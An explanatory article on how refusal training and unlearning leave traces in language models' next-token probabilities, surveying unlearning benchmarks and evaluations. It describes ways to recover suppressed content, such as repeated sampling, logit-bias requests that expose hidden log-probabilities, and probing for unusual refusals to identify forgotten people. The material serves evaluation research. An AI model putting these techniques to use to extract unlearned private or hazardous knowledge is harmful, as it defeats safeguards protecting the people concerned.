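# What safety interventions leave behind in a language model's next-token probabilities

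## Logits, log-probabilities and what a safety intervention changes

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary is the model's fixed list of tokens. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, including those that would make no sense, and a separate procedure then picks one. Users normally see only the chosen tokens, and developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests or forget private data mostly check those too. The scores may still carry the content that the developers wanted to suppress, and researchers have begun to measure how much of it remains and what kind of access a person needs to read it.

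### From scores to text

The raw score is the logit. To produce it, the model multiplies its last hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for the text so far, by an output matrix with one row per token. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

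An invented example uses a vocabulary of six tokens (Paris, Rome, Oslo, Cairo, "the", "seven") and the prompt "Mira Voss was born in the city of". Voss is fictitious, and a model with no information about her might give the tokens the logits 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0 and −2. Their exponentials sum to about 35.8. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 56.1% for Paris, 20.6% for Rome, 12.5% for Oslo, 7.6% for Cairo, 2.8% for "the" and 0.4% for "seven".

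The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. Cairo's is −2.58 nats and Paris's is −0.58, a gap of 2 nats, which equals the gap between their logits. A drop of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10 nats divides it by about 22,000. Researchers prefer logprobs for unlikely tokens because −15 and −40 nats would both round to zero as percentages.

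A token's rank is its place when the vocabulary is ordered from most to least probable, so Cairo has rank 4. The tail consists of the tokens that rank too low to come up in ordinary use. A six-token vocabulary barely has a tail, but real vocabularies are far larger. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the model that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues studied in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), nearly all the probability was on between one and a thousand tokens, and the tail held tens of thousands.

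The decoding method is the procedure that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the token at rank 1, which is Paris. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. Temperature divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution. At *T* = 0.5, Cairo falls from 7.6% to 1.5%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. With *p* = 0.8, the set is Paris, Rome and Oslo, so Cairo can never appear.

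The tail of the next-token distribution carries information, even though top-p sampling discards it because it makes bad text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 passages from Wikipedia, swapped one word in the first sentence for a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions before and after. They measured the difference with KL divergence, a standard distance between distributions that gives most weight to the most likely tokens, and by counting the bits that differed in the stored probabilities. Far from the swapped word, the KL divergence could fall to zero while the bit count did not. Morris and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining information lies in the low-probability tokens.

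### One greedy answer, several distributions

Suppose that a second model's training data did include the fact that Voss was born in Cairo. Its logit for Cairo is 7 and its other logits match those above. Two developers then try to suppress the fact with different methods, producing models A and B.

| | Never learned | Learned | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 56.1% | 1.8% | 40.5% | 60.7% |
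| Rome | 20.6% | 0.7% | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| Oslo | 12.5% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Cairo | 7.6% | 97.1% | 33.2% | 0.0075% |
| "the" | 2.8% | 0.09% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| "seven" | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Cairo's logit | 1 | 7 | 2.8 | −6 |
| Cairo's log-probability (nats) | −2.58 | −0.03 | −1.10 | −9.50 |

Under greedy decoding, A, B and the model that never learned the fact all answer Paris, so a tester who reads only that answer would pass both A and B. Under plain sampling, A produces Cairo one time in three, and B about once in 13,000 tries.

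Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that most evaluations rely on greedy output, a single point of the distribution, although deployed models usually sample. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *TOFU* of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the greedy answer becomes wrong but the probability of the forgotten answer does not change.

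### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers use two interventions that can produce such a gap between text and distribution, and the two have different aims.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice as a binary boundary, where the model should either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with safe-completions, which multiplies a safety score for the answer by a helpfulness score to get the reward. A model therefore does well by giving general guidance and leaving out operational detail, and it still refuses where no safe answer exists. Both methods reward the written answer, so a model can earn the full reward with its underlying knowledge intact. One of the paper's examples suggests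 this happens. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, then refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, typically through further training that makes the unwanted text less likely. The data to remove form the forget set, and the data on which performance must hold up form the retain set. Demand for unlearning comes partly from privacy law and copyright, and partly from safety. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that refusal training fails against adversarial prompts, whereas a model without the hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it even when an attacker gets past its refusals. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

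Three benchmarks recur in this research. TOFU (Maini and colleagues) has 200 fictitious author profiles with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, which researchers first teach to a model and then partly remove. MUSE (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and tests, among other things, whether an outsider can detect that the removed text was in the training data. WMDP (Li and colleagues) uses four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

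### The retrained reference

After successful unlearning, Cairo should be about as likely as it is under a retrained reference, which is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. Several papers call this model the oracle, and the first column of the table shows its probabilities. It was not trained on anything about Voss, but it still gives Cairo a nonzero probability because Cairo is a city and a city fits the prompt.

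By this standard, a model retains information when its distribution differs from that of a model that never learned the content, in a way that points to the content. The forgotten answer may stay more likely than in the retrained reference (under-suppression, as in model A) or become less likely (over-suppression, as in model B). Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of loss, the negative log-probability that training normally reduces. After unlearning, the loss on the forget set may not have risen enough, or it may have risen abnormally high. Either can reveal that the model was once trained on the data. Model B almost never prints Cairo, but a reader of its full distribution would find this one capital city ranked below "seven" and might suspect that the answer had been suppressed.

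Over-suppression and under-suppression are easy to confuse because a lower loss means a higher probability. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models made-up facts, unlearned them, and selected the unlearned models that matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases of the same facts, those models' loss averaged 2.82 nats lower than for facts never learned, which is under-suppression. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, cites the figure as another case of over-suppression, which reverses its sign. Kaleem's own measurements do show over-suppression. On GPT-2 Small, a model that never learned the birth cities of some invented people gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, while the unlearned models averaged between −28 and −46.

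A drop in log-probability does not by itself point to the unlearned content, because unlearning can damage a model generally. Kaleem also scored invented people whom no model had learned about. Negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method, lowered the log-probability of their assigned cities too, by 10 to 17 nats. Only the further drop on the forget set is evidence of what the model once learned. Kaleem's test also starts from the correct answer and looks up its score. Success at this does not establish that the answer could be picked out of the distribution without knowing it beforehand, which is harder.

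Researchers often express how well a measurement separates two groups as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups, and values near 1 or 0 mean almost complete separation, in opposite directions.

A correct answer from an unlearned model proves little without a reference model for comparison. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models about a news article on a Polish bus route whose number was to change from 666 to 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each produced 669 in the most revealing of 64 samples. The retrained model did too, although it had never trained on the article. Perhaps 669 is a good guess for a replacement. Whatever the reason, the evidence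 that an unlearned model retains information from the article is how much more often it gives 669 than the retrained model does.

Retraining a large model just to serve as a test reference costs too much, so the cleanest comparisons come from small models and invented facts. Kaleem's models, for example, have 124 million and 596 million parameters. There is also no single correct reference. When Yang and Yeung retrained theirs from scratch, the score of an individual fact changed by up to 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten, and by up to 2.92 nats in one family of models. A smaller gap between a model and its reference may be retraining noise.

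A partial substitute is to score comparable facts that the model was never trained on. Yang and Yeung measure how much the loss on each forgotten fact has changed from the original base model, and compare this with the change on never-learned facts of the same type. On a test set of models with known histories, the method rejected the model that still held the facts in all 45 cases, and accepted the retrained reference in 44. The test is one-sided and checks only for under-suppression.

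Comparing a refusal-trained model with the retrained reference, which never learned the content, shows how much a person could gain by reading the refusal-trained model's probabilities. A difference between the two doesn't mean refusal training failed, because it was never intended to make them match.

The answer's probability may also look ordinary at the output while earlier layers of the network still encode the answer. Comparing final outputs cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires access to the model's internals.

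### Levels of access

What anyone can learn from a distribution depends on how much of it they can see. Morris and colleagues distinguish several situations for a model behind an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. With the weights added at the far end, the levels look like this for the Voss example:

| Access | What the user receives | Cairo in model A | Cairo in model B |
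|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The chosen tokens | Appears in about a third of samples | Appears in about 1 of 13,000 samples |
| Top-k logprobs (here k = 3) | Log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens | Listed second, at −1.10 | Missing from the list |
| Logprobs with logit bias | The same list, after the user adds a chosen number to a token's logit | −1.10 | −9.50, after a short calculation |
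| Full logits | The raw score of every token | 2.8 | −6 |
| Weights | The model itself | 2.8, plus all intermediate layers | −6, plus all intermediate layers |

The calculation in the third row takes two requests. In the first, which has no bias, model B returns Paris at −0.50 and leaves Cairo off the list. In the second, the user adds 10 to Cairo's logit, using a setting that developers offer for steering word choice. This raises the logit from −6 to 4 and puts Cairo first, 1 nat above Paris. Subtracting the 10 puts Cairo 9 nats below Paris, so its log-probability without the bias is −9.50. Providers have changed what they allow over the years, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned full logits.

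People who audit models divide the same range differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (limited access to internals, including logits and log-probabilities) and white-box (full access to activations, gradients and logits). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses numbered levels, with the reply text at level 0, log-probabilities at level 1 and hidden states at levels 2 to 7. Its level 1 covers the tokens the model wrote and the entropy of the distribution at each step (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), but does not list the alternative tokens. An auditor at that level could see that model B gave Paris a fairly high probability, but not what probability it gave Cairo.

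## What unlearning does to the probability of the forgotten answer

Models A and B in the Voss example are invented, but real unlearning methods produce both kinds of model. The result depends on how strongly the method keeps lowering the answer's probability once the answer is already unlikely, and on what counteracts this.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so every step raises the loss on the forgotten answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as minimising log *p*. For an answer that consists of a single token *a*, the softmax formula gives

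log *p*ₐ = *z*ₐ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The first term contributes 1 to the derivative with respect to the answer's own logit and nothing to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit is minus that token's probability. So

∂ log *p*ₐ / ∂*z*ₐ = 1 − *p*ₐ

∂ log *p*ₐ / ∂*z*ⱼ = −*p*ⱼ for every other token *j*

An appendix to *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reaches the same result by differentiating the softmax. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size η lowers the answer's logit by η(1 − *p*ₐ) and raises every other logit by η*p*ⱼ, for a total increase equal to that decrease.

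Suppose that training could move the logits directly, with a step size of 1. In the model that learned Voss's birthplace, Cairo has 97.1% of the probability, so the first step would lower its logit by only 0.03. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a rival loss, criticizes gradient ascent because its push is weak while the model is confident in the answer and strong once the answer is unlikely. When Cairo has fallen to 7.6%, its probability in the retrained reference, the push has grown to 0.92, and nothing in the formula makes training stop there. In model B, where Cairo has 0.0075%, one step lowers Cairo's logit by almost exactly 1 and raises Paris's by 0.61. Cairo's log-probability falls from −9.50 to −10.96 nats, and the next step is just as strong.

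Real training changes weights that many prompts share, so the logits do not move this neatly, but it still matters that nothing slows gradient ascent down. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple linear classifier that the gradient stays the same size on examples the model has already unlearned, so the outputs can drift at a steady rate for as long as training lasts. On TOFU, they found that gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, but then the model lost its general usefulness and wrote gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

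### Negative preference optimisation

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forgotten answer as a rejected response with no preferred partner. Its loss for one example is

(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning began, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating with respect to log *p* gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

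*w* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, a pattern that *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also describes. How fast it shrinks depends heavily on β.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 nats | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
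| 20 nats | 1 | 0.24 | about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 36 nats | 1 | 0.053 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With β = 1, NPO has nearly stopped pushing the answer's probability down after a fall of 10 nats. It is still pushing after 36 nats with β = 0.1, the value that both Kaleem and Yang and Yeung used. At that point *r*^β is e^−3.6, or 0.027, so the weight is 2 × 0.027 / 1.027, about 0.05. The weight multiplies a push of nearly 1, because the answer's probability is close to zero. The resulting push of about 0.05 is larger than the 0.03 with which gradient ascent began on Cairo. An answer that starts near certainty is therefore still falling after a drop of 36 nats, unless something else counteracts the push.

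Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and that it becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Neither result shows that NPO stops where the retrained reference would be. Some newer losses weaken as unlearning proceeds. CE-U pushes hard while the model is confident and weakly afterwards. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the push on the logits becomes exactly zero once the answer has dropped far enough below its competitors, although updates for other examples can still change the answer's probability.

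### What the retain set holds up

Most developers combine the forget loss with ordinary training on the retain set. Gradient difference, for example, adds this retain term to gradient ascent. Li and colleagues introduced RMU, or representation misdirection, alongside WMDP. Its forget loss instead moves the model's hidden activations on forget data towards a random direction at one layer. This loss doesn't include the answer's probability, so any change in that probability is a by-product.

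The retain term can stop the suppression early. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on TOFU with Llama 3 models of three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. It measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and size, the margin ended above the retrained reference model's, meaning the method had suppressed the correct token too little. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, and that model had lost its general usefulness.

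Yin and colleagues explain this as a balance between two opposing effects. The forget and retain questions in TOFU share much of their wording (about 44% of the forget set's word pairs also occur in the retain set), so training on the retain questions keeps the forget answers likely. Meanwhile, NPO's push against those answers fades in proportion to *p*^β. For gradient difference and RMU, whose push does not fade in this way, they assume rather than derive that the retain term sets a floor, but the measurements don't depend on that assumption.

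They then added a loss that keeps lowering the margin until it reaches the reference's level, but it overshot. On the smallest model, margins ended an average of 30.8 nats below the reference. Yin and colleagues also ran five membership tests, which use a model's scores or gradients to guess whether a text was in its training data. For one NPO variant, SimNPO, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.13, almost as far below chance as it had been above. Over all 14 methods, the average distance from chance barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32, as the forget set went from unusually likely to unusually unlikely.

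### Where the probability goes

The probability that the answer loses goes to other tokens. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues that each of them gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so the runner-up, perhaps a synonym, becomes the most likely token and reveals the secret. This argument assumes that the differences between the other tokens' logits stay the same. The exact gradient favours the runner-up even more, because it raises the logits of more likely tokens more. In the Voss example, the single step from model B raises Paris from 60.7% to 70.4% and lowers Rome from 22.3% to 17.6%.

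Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, call this kind of shift the "probability seesaw effect". They compared the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning on prompts about private data. Where the original Llama 2 model had several plausible candidates, suppression first lowered the probability of the top token and raised that of another likely one. In their NPO model, the former runner-up became the most likely token. Further suppression lowered the probability of the new top tokens too, until the probability was on random tokens, as in their gradient-ascent model. A Gemma model, which started with one dominant candidate, went straight to a flatter spread over random tokens.

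The formula for a single token accounts only for the first stage. The second probably comes from unlearning many answers at once, because a token that gains probability on one prompt may be the forgotten answer to another, and the model uses the same weights for both. Anyone reading the resulting answers could tell that the model had been damaged. When asked for a private mailing address, the original model recited it, and the unlearned ones repeated "at". GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers to forget-set questions at 4.90 out of 5 for the original model, and at 1.01 and 1.11 for the gradient-ascent and NPO versions that Xu and colleagues analysed.

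### Testing on models with known contents

Wrong answers and low probabilities do not establish whether the fact is gone. Kaleem built a test for this out of models whose contents are known. The material was 156 fictional people, each born in one of 12 cities, and every city's name was a single token. Of these people, 48 formed the forget set and 60 the retain set. The other 48 were controls about whom no model learned anything. Kaleem used GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and made three kinds of comparison model, called anchors:

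- The present anchor learned the facts and never went through unlearning.
- The absent anchor is a retrained reference.
- The suppressed anchor went through NPO with its lower layers frozen. Only the last block of layers could change, or roughly the last quarter of the network, so everything the frozen part encoded about the facts is still there.

Kaleem compared these with models unlearned with ordinary NPO, gradient difference or RMU. For a fair comparison, each model had to answer at most 15% of forget questions correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the retain set, and stay within 1.2 times its earlier perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Gradient difference never met all three criteria. RMU failed on GPT-2 and only just qualified on Qwen3, after extra training. NPO qualified in two of three runs on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to relax its perplexity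 limit to 1.35 times.

Answers to questions could not distinguish the suppressed anchors from the absent one. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, whether the questions used the training wording or new paraphrases. Three internal tests did distinguish them:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the birth city from the model's hidden state, reached 0.81 to 0.91.
- The logit lens, which reads a token distribution from an intermediate layer, reached 0.88 to 1.00.
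- Relearning reached 0.65 to 0.80. Here Kaleem fine-tuned the model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half.

The probability of the correct city separated every unlearned model from the retrained reference, with AUROCs between 0.10 and 0.17. These low values mean that the unlearned models tended to give the correct city less probability than the reference did. On GPT-2, the reference's log-probability averaged −9.0 nats. The unlearned models' averages ranged from −46 to −28, with suppressed anchors at both ends and the two NPO models in between. On Qwen3, the reference averaged −11.4 nats, and the suppressed anchors went down to about −70.

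The table splits each model's gap from the reference (in nats) into two parts, the general damage measured on the control people and the additional drop on the forgotten people.

| Model | Fall on never-taught people | Further fall on forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed in the last block | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, suppressed in the last three blocks | 10.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
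| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 15.9 and 16.8 | 7.8 and 9.7 | 23.7 and 26.5 |
| Qwen3, suppressed in the last block (two runs) | 20.6 and 21.4 | 38.8 and 39.4 | 59.4 and 60.8 |
| Qwen3, suppressed in the last seven blocks | 13.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 10.0 to 14.6 | 13.2 to 31.5 | 23.2 to 46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

For NPO on GPT-2, about two thirds of the fall was unrelated to the particular people in the forget set. This may be because each of the 12 cities was the right answer for about four of the forgotten people, so training pushed all 12 down after very similar prompts. RMU caused almost none of this wider fall, and its small effect on the controls could be chance. On Qwen3, the facts scored lowest in the models that certainly still contained them, so a larger fall does not indicate more thorough removal.

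The internal tests gave conflicting results for the ordinary methods. On Qwen3, linear probes at about three quarters of the network's depth gave AUROCs of 0.54 for both NPO and RMU, level with the retrained reference, which suggested that the facts were gone. With the logit lens, NPO's intermediate scores (0.32 to 0.42) were below the reference's and RMU's (0.76) were above them. Relearning tests suggested that both methods had left knowledge behind, with scores of 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. RMU even relearned faster than the model that had never undergone unlearning. On GPT-2, too, the probes suggested that the NPO models had lost the facts, but the models relearned them faster than that would imply.

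Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their old values even when a linear probe can no longer find a signal in the hidden states. If so, a probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that unlearning removed the information. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one retrained reference and has no measure of how much the result varies by chance.

Kaleem also tried a rule from an unpublished earlier version of the study. Under this rule, unlearning counted as specific to the forget set if activations there moved at least 1.5 times as far as on the controls. The rule got known cases wrong, so the distance activations move is a poor guide to what information remains. On GPT-2, it rejected LEACE, a procedure that provably removes all linearly readable information about the city, and on Qwen3 it accepted one of the suppressed anchors.

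The low answer probability was the only signal that flagged every unlearned model without access to the weights. This result comes from two small models and 48 one-token facts per model, so it could differ for longer answers and real-world knowledge. Such measurements are also easy to get wrong. A padding error in Kaleem's earlier pipeline scored one correct answer at −3.94 nats instead of −0.0012.

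### Two opposite errors

The 2.82-nat gap that Yang and Yeung report is a gap in loss, so it indicates the opposite error, though Kaleem cites it as the same phenomenon. Yang and Yeung describe the models that showed this gap as retaining knowledge.

Their experiment was broader than Kaleem's, with 820 candidate unlearned models across 45 combinations of model and random seed (nine models from five families, five seeds each). Each combination had only four facts to forget. The 2.82-nat gap comes only from candidates that matched the reference on the training wording, which rules out any model whose log-probability for the answer was 30 nats too low on that wording. Kaleem's selection rule limited how many answers could be correct but set no minimum for their probability, so it accepted models that heavily suppressed them. This difference in selection alone could explain much of the contrast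 between the papers.

Another result in Yang and Yeung's paper does agree with Kaleem. Gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with a retain term, raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's, even after a search over 32 configurations. But the same method can make an answer far too unlikely in some candidates and leave it recoverable by paraphrase in others. Yang and Yeung also tested candidates from gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion, which steers the model's distribution on the forget set back to the base model's. When they reworded the questions, between 77% and 87% of the candidates still held the facts, because training had suppressed only particular phrasings.

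Yang and Yeung's results also show the limits of any test that examines only outputs. Their screen, the one-sided comparison with never-learned facts, excluded 498 of the 820 candidates. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung also took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers, changing nothing else. These models passed the screen in 28 of 45 combinations. In 12, they passed a fuller set of output tests, which also checked for over-suppression and for damage to other knowledge.

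The Voss example shows why. The model that learned the fact and the one that never did differ only in Cairo's logit, which is 7 in the first and 1 in the second. Subtracting 6 from the first model's logit makes their distributions on that prompt identical, so no measurement of the output there could tell them apart, although the first model still stores the fact. Subtracting a fixed 10 worked where the result happened to land near the reference. Relearning would reveal the subtraction, according to Yang and Yeung, and so would access to the weights.

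Comparison with never-learned facts also fails when the forgotten answer can be guessed. On TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, because much of their content can be guessed from the style of the other profiles. New questions of the same kind had a loss of about 8. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs because even perfect unlearning could not have raised the loss on the forgotten answers to 8.

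### From a trace to the answer

Someone who notices odd outputs from a model may conclude that the developer made it unlearn something, that the unlearned material covered a certain subject, or that the forgotten answer was a certain word. The evidence strongly supports the first conclusion but only weakly supports the last.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to tell unlearned models from originals, using either the text of their responses or numerical outputs. Its accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. The main experiments used NPO and RMU as the unlearning methods and took questions from WMDP and from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The traces of unlearning were easier to detect in larger models and were clearest in the hidden state just before the logits, a state ordinary users cannot see. Because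 the classifier works on unrelated prompts, it can detect unlearning without indicating what was forgotten.

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can tell which question a model was made to forget. Its benchmark, FUMA, uses Llama 2 models that have each unlearned one question-and-answer pair through gradient difference. The attacker must pick the forgotten question out of five without being given the answer. Choosing by the model's loss on each question was right 19.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GPT-4, reading the models' replies, was right 22.5% of the time. An attacker who also had the model from before unlearning could compare losses and was right 49.3% of the time. An attacker with the weights could compare gradients in the small add-on layers trained during unlearning against gradients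 elsewhere in the model, and was right 99% of the time.

These figures do not contradict Kaleem's. Deepak and colleagues scored questions without the answer, whereas Kaleem scored the answer itself.

Methods that teach a model to refuse reveal the forgotten subject more easily. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, inserted names into question templates and looked for unusual refusals. From text alone, they identified the forgotten people or organisations every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts. The attacker needed questions known to be outside the forget set, and those questions also had to contain the names. A refusal can itself disclose private information, as when a medical assistant refuses to discuss one patient's HIV treatment. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines leakage as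 the ability to tell that a record was unlearned, as distinct from the ability to tell that the model once trained on it.

Recovering the answer is harder. Repeated sampling may produce it if it is still too likely, and its low probability might identify it if it is too unlikely. For example, someone with a list of 12 possible birth cities could measure each city's probability for the forgotten person and for people the model never learned about, then look for the city with the largest drop between the two. The comparison matters because some cities are always less likely than others. The list also matters because many senseless tokens in the full vocabulary have very low probabilities too.

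Kaleem's results make this plausible. The scores of forgotten people's correct cities fell 7 to 44 nats further than those of the cities assigned to controls. But these are averages across people, and Kaleem does not report how the 12 cities ranked for any one forgotten person. The wrong cities may have fallen almost as far. The method would also certainly miss some people, because the GPT-2 suppressed anchors still answered 14.6% of forget questions correctly, and on those questions the true city was the most likely candidate rather than the least likely.

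No one seems to have published a test of whether the lowest-scoring candidate in an unlearned model's output is the forgotten answer. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related attack that guesses the tokens whose probabilities rise or fall the most, but it needs access to intermediate layers. Kaleem has released code, data and runs, so ranking the 12 cities by score for each of the 48 forgotten people would take little work. Random guessing would find the right city for about four of them.

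## Finding a suppressed answer by repeated sampling or in the top-ranked alternatives

If a model still gives the forgotten answer a fair probability, as model A does with Cairo, anyone who asks the same question enough times will get that answer, even without seeing the log-probabilities.

Scholten and colleagues propose judging unlearning by the whole output distribution to catch such leaks. Because there are too many possible replies to list, they sample *n* replies to a question, score each for how much it reveals, and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next reply leaks. With a yes-or-no score and no leak in *n* samples, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 1,024 clean samples, the leak probability is at most about 0.29% at that confidence level. Model B, which prints Cairo about once in 13,000 tries, would usually produce 1,024 clean samples, and lowering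 the bound to its actual rate would take about 40,000. Graded scores, such as the share of the correct answer's words that a reply repeats, need a looser bound, which cannot fall below 3.8% with 1,024 samples even if none of them reveals anything.

One of their tests used a Llama 2 model from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. A reply counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10%. The measured leak rates are lower than these bounds, and some of the leaks may be guesses, which can't be ruled out without comparing against a model never trained on the books.

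Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 replies to a single TOFU question and found that methods with the same greedy score could have very different distributions. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average over samples matched the greedy score, but individual replies varied widely. To reduce this variation, they add a loss to NPO that makes the next-token distribution more concentrated for forget questions, so that repeated samples give almost the same reply. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model is confident in its reply. This temperature change affects only how the decoder picks tokens, so anyone who can read log-probabilities can still see the alternatives.

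### The most revealing of k samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that an average over samples understates the risk, because a persistent user needs only one leak. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* replies:

leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

Each score *S* lies between 0 and 1. If the score is yes or no and each sample leaks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 5% chance per sample becomes 40% over 10 samples and 96% over 64.

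To estimate leak@k for a question, they draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number *c* that leak. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one leak:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 10 of 200 samples leak, the estimate for *k* = 64 is 98%. The correct value for a true rate of 5% is 96%, but that rate can also produce counts other than 10. The estimates average out to the correct value over all possible counts, so the estimator is unbiased. Inserting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives estimates that are too low on average.

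For graded scores, they sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, set *s*₀ = 0, and apply the same calculation at every threshold:

Σⱼ (*s*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ₋₁) (1 − C(*j* − 1, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*))

Taking the highest score in a single batch of *k* samples would also be right on average, but noisier.

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 samples per question at various combinations of temperature and top-p. They tested TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, the news part of MUSE with Llama 2 7B, and the biology part of WMDP with Zephyr 7B. For TOFU, they used a classifier to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. Scholten and colleagues had scored TOFU replies by word overlap, which can mislead. One reply scored 0.8 out of 1 despite giving an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction, because the rest of the sentence matched the correct answer.

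Leakage generally rose with *k*, and top-p affected it more than temperature did. On TOFU, the score stayed nearly flat with a top-p of 0.2, even at temperature 1, but rose with a top-p of 1, even at temperature 0.2. In the Voss example, for instance, model A gives Paris 40.5%, so a top-p of 0.2 excludes every other token, including Cairo. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 keeps every token and only reduces Cairo from 33% to 27%. Temperature matters much more for an answer far below the top. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies every gap between log-probabilities by five, so in model B Cairo drops from 9 nats below Paris to 45 nats below.

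Longer answers often leak through their first token. Once sampling has produced an unlikely first token, the model tends to give the later tokens of the answer increasingly high probabilities. One MUSE question is about the price of a driving test, which is £45.50. In the samples that leaked this answer, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of 18% after the pound sign, and then gave "5" a probability of 64%.

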